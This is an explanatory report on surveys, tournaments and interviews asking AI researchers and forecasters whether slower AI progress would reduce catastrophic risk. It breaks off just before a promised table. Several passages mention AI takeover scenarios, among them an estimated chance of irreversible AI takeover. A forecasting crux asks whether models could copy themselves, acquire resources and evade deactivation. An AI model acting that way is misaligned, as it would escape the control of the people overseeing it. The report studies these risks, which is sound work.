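# Expert and forecaster judgments on whether slower AI progress reduces catastrophic risk

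## How a slower pace could change the risk, and how people are asked about it

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe, meaning a very large harm such as the death of a tenth of humanity or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Some of them also think the same technology would be safer if it arrived later or more gradually. Nobody can test this by experiment, since there is only one world to try it in. Instead, survey teams and forecasting organisations have asked thousands of AI researchers, as well as practised forecasters and specialists in AI safety, about risk and pace. The answers show what informed people believe, but it is harder to determine how far those beliefs deserve trust.

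Each study defines catastrophe in its own way. A forecast about the death of 10% of the world's population can't be compared directly with a forecast about AI systems seizing power, because they are about different events.

### Why extra time might help

To make a powerful AI system safe, researchers have to work out how to make it pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment), how to see what is going on inside it (interpretability), and how to test it. Safety also takes institutions, such as regulators, outside auditors and agreements between countries. If AI capabilities grow faster than the research and institutions develop, people will face dangerous systems before they know how to handle them.

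Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May and June 2026 answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, forecasters and members of the public. When explaining their forecasts, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

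Time alone does not reduce the risk, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with an economic model of an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, developing stronger AI models and safety research. In the paper's example scenario, the monthly chance of catastrophe from the most advanced AI model, without protection, would be about 57 times the limit that a regulator wants to impose, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all of the company's computing power goes to safety, so reaching the limit takes at least 17.2 months. If the research were half as productive, the minimum would double to almost three years. These inputs are judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

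When the extra time comes probably matters too. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangerous models to come. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) similarly expects moderate safety progress in the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do), then a burst of progress once researchers can study the real system, and diminishing returns after that.

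*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out, as one of the arguments for speed, that alignment research may depend on having capable AI, both to study and to help do the research. If so, slowing AI also slows alignment research, and little useful work gets done in the extra years.

### Four kinds of future

If someone could watch each of 100 equally likely futures twice, once with faster AI progress and once with slower progress, every future would fall into one of four cases. The counts below are invented.

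| | Safe at the slower pace | Catastrophe at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe at the faster pace** | 70 (safe at either pace) | 4 (harmed by delay) |
| **Catastrophe at the faster pace** | 14 (the time-sensitive band) | 12 (catastrophe at either pace) |

In the 70 futures that are safe at either pace, perhaps alignment turns out to be easy, or AI never becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In the 12 that end in catastrophe at either pace, the problem is too hard to solve even with the extra time, or nobody uses that time well. People who want to slow AI hope to prevent catastrophe in the 14 futures of the time-sensitive band, where it happens only at the faster pace.

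In the remaining 4 futures, which are easy to overlook, a catastrophe happens *because* progress was slower. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could cause this. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. Or a pause might come too early, look pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build very advanced AI, including some with no money for a safety team.

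Slower progress can also increase risk by lengthening the time that dangerous AI models are in use, since they could go wrong in any month they run. In Gan's model, if safety research achieved nothing, a company that put less computing power into stronger models would end up with a higher total risk than one going at full speed.

In the table, catastrophe happens in 26 futures at the faster pace (14 plus 12) and in 16 at the slower pace (4 plus 12). The net effect of delay is the difference of 10 futures, which equals the time-sensitive band minus the futures harmed by delay (14 minus 4). Someone who believed that the band held 30 futures and that delay would harm 20 would also get 10, but would see far more at stake in the choice of pace. Most studies collect only totals like the 26 and the 16, so estimating the size of the band from them requires further assumptions.

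The sorting also depends on which two paces one compares. Amodei has in mind a delay of a year or two. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors propose holding back superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans) until 2040. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. A longer delay should move some futures from "catastrophe at either pace" into the time-sensitive band, but it also allows more time for a pause to fail in one of the ways Bostrom lists.

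The four cases count only catastrophes that AI causes, but a decision about pace would also have to weigh the harms that AI might prevent. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might cure. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares AI with other threats to humanity's survival. It roughly estimates that each additional year of alignment research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats add only about 0.003 points a year, so waiting looks much safer on that comparison. The comparison is much closer when it includes engineered pandemics and other future technologies, because together they might be as dangerous this century as AI, and a well-aligned AI might help contain them.

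### Five ways of asking

Researchers have put the matter to people in five main ways.

1. *Which pace of progress would you prefer?* The answer reveals whether someone thinks that slower AI would be better all things considered. It mixes risk with everything else that person cares about, so someone who expects delay to prevent catastrophes may still choose speed for the sake of earlier medical cures.

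2. *How likely is a catastrophe?* The answer reveals how large the danger looks at whatever pace the respondent expects. That puts a rough ceiling on the time-sensitive band, since a slower pace cannot avert more catastrophes than would otherwise happen, but it does not show how much of the danger depends on pace.

3. *How likely is a catastrophe if progress is slow, and how likely if it is rapid?* Each answer is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else is true. The pair reveals how closely a person associates speed with danger.

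4. *How likely is a catastrophe if AGI arrives in a given period?* The answers reveal whether people expect a late arrival to go better than an early one, and by how much.

5. *How likely is a catastrophe with a given lead time?* Lead time is extra time for safety work before anyone builds much more capable AI. The answers reveal what people think such time is worth when developers can use it on purpose.

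Questions about arrival dates and questions about lead time can concern quite different years. If AGI comes in 2045 instead of 2035, most of the added decade may pass with systems too weak for researchers to learn much about AGI from them. A year of lead time at the end comes when systems are nearly as capable as the ones people fear. On Bostrom's picture of safety progress, or Amodei's, that year could be worth several of the earlier ones. A person could therefore answer, without contradiction, that a later arrival date helps a little and that a year of lead time helps a lot.

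In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ties different amounts of lead time to different political conditions. Ten years of lead time come with strong international cooperation, one to three years with action by the US government, and two to nine months with a single company that is ahead of its rivals and willing to use up its lead. If a specialist gives a lower risk for the ten-year plan, part of the improvement may come from governments that take the problem seriously and would presumably do other useful things besides waiting.

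### Progress that turns out slow, and progress that someone slows

AI progress can be slow because the technology proves difficult or because people decide to hold it back. So if a forecaster gives a low risk under slow progress and a high risk under rapid progress, the difference should not be read as the benefit of slowing AI down.

LEAP's questions mostly concern the technology. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%. These are predictions of what will happen, and they do not assume that any government has intervened. Bostrom separates the two reasons for a slower pace. The date at which AGI becomes possible depends largely on technical difficulty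 and investment, while a pause after that date is, at least in some scenarios, a deliberate choice.

The difference matters because a forecaster who learns that AI in 2030 is still only an assistant also learns that the technology was harder than many people thought, and perhaps that dangerous systems are a long way off. A law that slows companies down provides no such evidence about the technology.

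The resulting error can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is either hard to build, so progress will be slow whatever anyone does, or easy to build, so it will be rapid unless somebody intervenes. Out of 100 possible futures, she assigns 50 to each case. She expects a catastrophe in 1 of the 50 "hard" futures and 10 of the 50 "easy" ones, so her conditional forecasts are, correctly, 2% if progress is slow and 20% if it is rapid. Now suppose a government slows AI down in the "easy" futures. She thinks the extra time would prevent 3 of the 10 catastrophes and the disruption would cause 1 new one, leaving 8 in 50, or 16%. The policy lowers the risk in those futures by 4 percentage points, whereas subtracting her two forecasts would have suggested 18.

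The error can also go the other way. Progress might be slow because of a war between great powers, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that war could make AI more dangerous by increasing competition between countries. A forecaster with such a war in mind would give slow progress a higher risk than a peaceful, planned slowdown would carry.

One estimate of the effect of deliberate slowing comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% if outside assessors hold each company to a maximum level of risk. The organisation gives these numbers only as an illustration. They also reflect more than pace, because the same rules would push companies to withdraw models that misbehave and to choose safer designs that cost more.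 Policies nearly always combine slowing with other changes like these, so it is hard to ask anyone about the slowing alone. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and objects to treating the danger as a roll of dice with fixed odds. He thinks its size depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do.

### Who answers

Published AI researchers are the largest group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023, of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. These researchers know the technology first-hand, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the politics and economics that also shape the outcome.

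Superforecasters, unlike AI experts, are generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that have since been settled, typically about events a few months or years away. Most have no special training in AI, and their record does not include any catastrophe of the kind discussed here. LEAP asks both groups the same questions so that readers can compare their answers.

AI safety specialists, such as Greenblatt, study the problem full time and can say what they would do with another year. There are far fewer of them than AI researchers. People who think the danger is small rarely make a career of studying it, so this group's estimates will probably run high regardless of the actual risk.

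Forecasts also come from sites such as Metaculus, where anyone can register and post a probability, and the site combines the answers into a community forecast. In 2022 that forecast gave even odds of AGI arriving by 2041. Users can revise their numbers as news comes in, unlike respondents to a one-off survey. However, people choose whether to take part, and the community forecast on an obscure question may reflect only a handful of them.

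## Surveys asking AI researchers whether they want slower progress

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how fast they wanted AI to progress, as part of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. About 35% preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed.

### The question about pace

Grace and colleagues asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the following five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

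| Preferred rate | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Almost 80% of respondents chose the current speed or one step slower or faster. Three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower".

Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that careful developers would fall behind careless ones, so respondents were judging something close to pace itself. Real policies rarely affect all projects equally, and a researcher who answered "somewhat slower" could, without contradiction, oppose a law that slowed only American companies.

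"Current speed" meant the speed of AI progress in late 2023, after a rapid year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most respondents thought their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. If progress has sped up since then, someone who chose "current speed" in 2023 might now prefer slower progress.

Grace and colleagues don't report how many people answered this question. They put most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short, and most of their questions about AI's effects on society got between about 650 and 1,350 answers. If 1,300 people answered the one about pace, chance alone could move the gap between "faster" and "slower" by about 4.6 percentage points in either direction. The actual gap was 3.7 points, so with that many answers, the survey can't establish which group is larger.

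The paper also does not break the answers down by type of researcher or by how much risk each person sees. A breakdown by perceived risk would be especially useful here. It should be possible, because Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised responses and nearly everyone in the survey gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome.

### Who took part

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the 2022 publications of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded to the survey. In a pilot, researchers who were offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than those offered nothing, so Grace and colleagues extended the offer to everyone.

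The main worry with a response rate this low is that people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply. The invitations gave recipients little to react to, since they described the topic only as the future of AI progress, though recipients could learn more by following the links in the email. Only 10% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so it is unlikely that activists on either side dominated the sample.

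Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. Most of these characteristics had little connection with respondents' predictions about when very advanced AI would arrive or how well it would turn out.

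They do not report the same check for the question about pace. Industry researchers gave slightly higher probabilities to good outcomes than academics did. If they also prefer faster progress, a sample with more of them would show more support for it.

The paper leaves unclear whether the people who had thought most about the subject were also the most worried. In one table, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about social impacts gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In another, the median estimate among people who had thought more is 5%. The two figures cannot both be right for the same group, because if 71% of people answer above 10%, the median is also above 10%.

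### The same survey on risk and safety research

Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in four ways. In one question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would eventually exist. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also saw one of three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

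| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The wording of the questions probably also affected the answers, since the median was higher for extinction caused by losing control of AI than for extinction caused by AI advances of any kind.

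About 64% of researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

Respondents agreed much more about safety research than about pace. Of the 1,329 who answered, 70% said society should give safety research higher priority. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, reports that a third of participants asked for "much more", over twice the share in 2016.

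Even without a breakdown, the totals limit how closely fear of AI and a wish to slow it can go together. Respondents were randomly assigned to questions, so those who answered one should resemble those who answered another. About 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while only 35% preferred slower progress. Even if everyone in the 35% also belonged to the 58%, 23% of all respondents saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction and did not want AI to slow down. The true share is probably higher, because the overlap is unlikely to be perfect. By the same arithmetic, at least 35% wanted more safety research but not slower progress.

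Researchers may want slower progress because of harms other than extinction, even if they consider extinction far-fetched. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality.

### Why a preferred pace is not a belief about risk

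Suppose a person simply wants things to go as well as possible on average. They will prefer the slower pace only if

*fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > cost of delay.*

The fall in the probability of catastrophe is the net effect of delay. During a delay, people also miss benefits such as earlier cures for diseases. Slower progress may have advantages unrelated to catastrophe, such as more time for workers to change jobs, which offset some of these losses.

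Two hypothetical researchers, Anna and Ben, both think slower progress would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8% and delay the benefits of advanced AI by five years. The reduced risk and the delay can then both be measured in years of those benefits.

Anna and Ben agree on every forecast but give opposite answers because they count different people. Anna includes future generations and thinks a catastrophe would destroy 400 years' worth of benefits. She values going slower at 0.02 × 400 = 8 years, which is more than the five years lost by going slower, so she answers "slower". Ben counts only the people alive today, who would lose about 40 years' worth. He values going slower at 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 years, which is less than five, so he answers "faster".

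People can also agree about pace while disagreeing about risk. Clara thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance at either pace. She is far more frightened than Anna, but she sides with Ben because she sees no safety benefit in waiting.

The survey therefore provides little evidence about the size of the time-sensitive band. Someone who prefers slower progress on these grounds must expect it to reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than the loss from delay divided by the loss from catastrophe. For Anna, that threshold is 5 ÷ 400, or 1.25 percentage points. For someone who thinks a catastrophe would destroy a million years' worth of benefits, it is 0.0005 percentage points. The 35% who wanted slower progress may think the band is large, or they may think it is tiny but the stakes are enormous.

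The five-year limit also makes the answers harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast from all respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A researcher who expects dangerous systems in the 2040s might see no use in slowing AI between 2023 and 2028 but strongly favour slowing it later. Amodei's view that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 was likewise about timing.

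Respondents' answers about alignment fit this reading but do not prove it. Fifty-four percent called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

### A newer survey, on developing AI "as quickly as possible"

Another large survey, from University College London, also touched on pace. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI-related papers since 2020, including scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The response rate was 7.6%.

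Respondents said how far they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". This is more extreme than any option in the 2023 survey, since someone who wants "much faster" progress may still want limits. About half the sample thought AGI was inevitable, and these researchers were much more likely to agree than the rest.

The group that was more enthusiastic about speed was also more likely to name catastrophe as its main worry. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked everyone for their biggest worry about AI, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who did not. The people who favored speed and the people who named these risks need not be the same individuals, since 5% is a small minority. But this suggests that a group's preferred pace is not a reliable guide to how much it fears AI.

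Believing that AGI is inevitable might encourage people both to rush towards it and to worry about it, since someone who thinks AGI is fantasy has little reason to do either. The survey cannot show whether people reason this way.

Only 1.6% of respondents named the speed of development as their greatest worry, and 1.0% said it was that progress might stall. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, and about 3% named existential risk.

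O'Donovan and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that most researchers see AI as a normal technology. They also criticise the 2023 survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. In their view, this treats respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and diverse their opinions are. The criticism has some merit for the risk estimates, but it matters less for the question about pace, where researchers gave a preference rather than a forecast.

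The two surveys also conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can think an existential catastrophe is possible without naming it as their greatest worry. Someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction can still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

### Halting AGI research

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its community about halting AGI research. The survey accompanied a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025) and had 475 respondents, of whom two-thirds worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 70% opposed the halt. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) says the halt would last until there are methods for fully controlling AGI systems.

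The 70% may not represent all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI reports that slightly over 55% chose the questions on reasoning and 31% chose those on AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 70% covers only the respondents who were interested enough in AGI to answer them.

Slower progress would only delay more capable AI, whereas the proposed halt would last until researchers had met a demanding condition, and nobody knows how long that would take or whether it is possible. Someone would also have to enforce a halt and decide which research counts as AGI research, while respondents to the 2023 survey could assume that everyone slowed down together. If safety researchers need more capable systems to study, a halt could also delay the methods needed to end it.

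Anna can want slower progress and still oppose a halt. Suppose she expects full control to take 50 years and thinks that waiting for it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 1%. By her estimate, the halt would gain 0.09 × 400 = 36 years of benefits and lose 50. She would choose "somewhat slower" in one survey and join the 70% in the other.

RTInsights reports that most respondents either did not support a halt or believed it would be unenforceable, but does not give the number who held each view. The distinction matters because someone who thinks a halt is unenforceable may still believe that a halt everyone obeyed would save lives.

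Doubts about AGI may also partly explain the opposition to a halt. O'Donovan and colleagues note that 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and anyone who considers AGI remote has little reason to halt research on it now. Most respondents did not favor a race to AGI either, since 77% prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and only 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

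Fewer than 5% of respondents to the 2023 survey wanted "much slower" progress, yet around 30% of those who answered AAAI's question did not oppose a complete stop. One would expect less support for the more drastic measure. Some of the 30% may have been undecided, and the two surveys' samples differ. The halt also applied only to AGI, so a respondent could support it and still hope for rapid progress in medical AI.

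### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews give a better idea of why researchers who fear rapid progress might still resist measures to slow it. *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that automates AI research. Such AI could make progress much faster because each generation of systems would help build the next. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

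The sample of 25 is small and far from random, so it cannot be used to estimate how common a view is in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found ten of the participants through professional contacts or recommendations and looked for others among people who had written papers on related topics. But 11 of the 25 worked, or had worked, at a frontier AI company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and industry researchers were the least likely to answer the 2023 survey.

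None of the interviewers' 14 main questions was about whether slower progress would be better, but pace came up when participants discussed risks and remedies. In 17 of the interviews, Field and colleagues identified a concern they call "adaptation lag", the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. Participants described regulators and other institutions falling behind the technology. In 18 interviews, participants saw automated AI research as a danger that would amplify other dangers. One participant, at a nonprofit, said, "It just speeds up other threat models."

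These are reasons to expect a time-sensitive band, but participants did not estimate its size, and a person who fears adaptation lag may not think any available policy would fix it. Field and colleagues also found that participants in 16 interviews doubted explosive growth, often because they expected shortages of computing power or data to limit it. If such limits hold, progress would slow without anyone deciding to slow it.

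The interviews came closest to covering a deliberate slowdown in their discussion of "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. Interviewers could raise the example of an international treaty against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously. Participants disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw problems.

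Some of their objections were practical. A researcher at a frontier company thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Others said enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. A forecasting researcher pointed out that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it tracks the danger it is supposed to prevent. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a system could reach that score without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it.

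Other objections were that restrictions could stop useful work. Another frontier company researcher argued that AI might reach a chosen threshold and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would do harm without reducing risk. A former frontier company researcher said timing was the difficulty, because a red line drawn too early "could handicap beneficial development" and one drawn too late is useless when people need it.

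Many participants were more comfortable with transparency measures, such as rules requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favoured such measures, though only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. The nonprofit researcher wanted mandatory reporting so that people could "make informed decisions as things develop". Reporting does not slow AI down by itself, but it could help governments recognise when slowing down would be worthwhile.

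## The 2022 risk tournament and the studies of why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity, and offered them money both for forecasting well and for persuading one another. The tournament demanded more of participants than the surveys of AI researchers, whose respondents did not have to defend their numbers.

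### How the tournament worked

Participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process designed to encourage accurate forecasts and written explanations that would improve other people's forecasts.

Most forecasting tournaments pay people after the events in question have been settled. This cannot work for a question about human extinction by 2100, because the organisers would have to wait 78 years to pay forecasters who correctly predicted survival and could never pay those who correctly predicted extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) raised this problem of slow feedback a few months before the XPT began.

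For its long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which judges forecasters by how well they predict other people's answers. A participant might put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% but expect the typical superforecaster to say 0.5%. She reports both numbers, and if the superforecasters' median turns out to be 0.4%, she scores well, whatever happens in 2100. The hope is that someone who can predict what other careful people will conclude has probably thought hard about the evidence they will consider.

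This method cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. It may also favour people with common views, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. This bias could explain why the tournament participants who best predicted others' answers also gave lower estimates of every risk. Superforecasters made up just over half of the participants and mostly gave low estimates, so anyone who shared their view would have found it easier to predict. Another possibility is that the best predictors had better judgment.

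### The forecasts, and how little they moved

The table gives median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The other experts in the tournament specialised in other risks.

| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the death of over 10% of people within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
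| a fall in the human population to under 5,000 ("extinction") | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few participants changed their minds over months of argument, even among the most active and despite the payments for persuasion.

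This stubbornness is hard to interpret because the debate itself had problems. Participants who commented on the announcement complained about slow, text-only discussion with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details of the question by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject, and 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern.

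The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so their results so far give little reason to trust one group over the other.

### A risk level is a ceiling

Each person forecast risk at the pace of progress they expected, so their forecast is the upper limit on the time-sensitive band, the catastrophes that a slower pace would prevent. That limit is 12 percentage points for someone at the experts' median and 2.13 points for someone at the superforecasters' median. Either person could also believe that pace makes no difference.

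The ceiling should be used with care, because a forecaster who is unsure how fast AI will progress gives an average over the possibilities. For example, a superforecaster might see a 10% chance of rapid progress, with a 12% risk of catastrophe if it happens and a 1% risk otherwise. Her overall forecast would be 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.1%, almost exactly the median. She could think that slowing AI would prevent up to 12 points of risk if progress turned out to be rapid. But since she thinks rapid progress is unlikely, slowing it would lower her overall forecast by at most 1.2 points.

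Forecasts may also assume some slowing already. If a forecaster expects governments to step in when AI starts to look dangerous, her estimate excludes the catastrophes they would prevent. Her estimate of the risk at full speed would be higher than the number she reports, and so would the limit on how much slowing could reduce that risk.

Forecasts with a deadline can overstate how much slower progress reduces risk, because they don't distinguish preventing a catastrophe from postponing it. If slower progress moves a catastrophe from 2095 to 2105, the risk "by 2100" falls even though the catastrophe still happens.

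### Bringing the two sides together

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that participants had not engaged enough, or had never heard the best arguments for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller, more intensive project run in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed.

The team chose 22 people for their opposing views. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the team expected them to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first candidates for the concerned group. Because of this selection, the study can help explain the disagreement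 but does not show how common either view is.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is far more extreme than the death of 10% of humanity. The sceptics' median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

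Each group could describe the other's arguments in terms close to the other's own, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. Much of the small change in forecasts came from events outside the debate, such as the release of GPT-4 and growing government and public attention to AI. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three mentioned the policy response.

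One of those three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research now seemed more likely. This person apparently thought that much of the danger depended on whether anyone slowed AI down. The sceptics may have been counting on restraint too. Their median forecast was a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions, high costs or some other reason, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

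### Searching for the questions that matter

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Nearly all of the ones they studied would have an answer by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how risky AI would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk that each person's answers implied if it did not happen.

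A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to make a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these requirements in a measure called value of information. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event in the crux, then

*value of information = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)].*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

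*D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).*

In one of the paper's examples, Alice sees a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. Learning whether it will happen would be only about 2% as valuable to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is close to the typical value of the concerned group's best cruxes.

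The question that most narrowed the gap between the groups was a more detailed version of Alice's. Participants forecast whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%.

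This question had its median effect on a pair of participants known in the paper as Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if METR found the abilities and down to 19.4% if it did not, while Blake would hardly move either way. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between them by roughly 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

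Even this small narrowing depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael gave the abilities a 31.5% chance of appearing. On that probability, Yael's forecast afterwards would average 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or 22.9%, the same as before. The researchers expected a narrowing because they used a compromise between Yael's and Blake's probabilities, about 22%, which makes it more likely that METR does not find the abilities and Yael's forecast falls.

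The answers to other questions would probably drive the groups further apart. One was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but most of the sceptics who answered would not change theirs. For both groups, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people who think as they do would change their minds.

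No single question about the next few years explained much of the disagreement. Several together might explain more, but the researchers did not ask for forecasts that combined them.

### Forecasts that assume a pause or a collapse in investment

Two of the cruxes concerned slower AI progress. The table shows the median forecasts, with risk again meaning an existential catastrophe by 2100.

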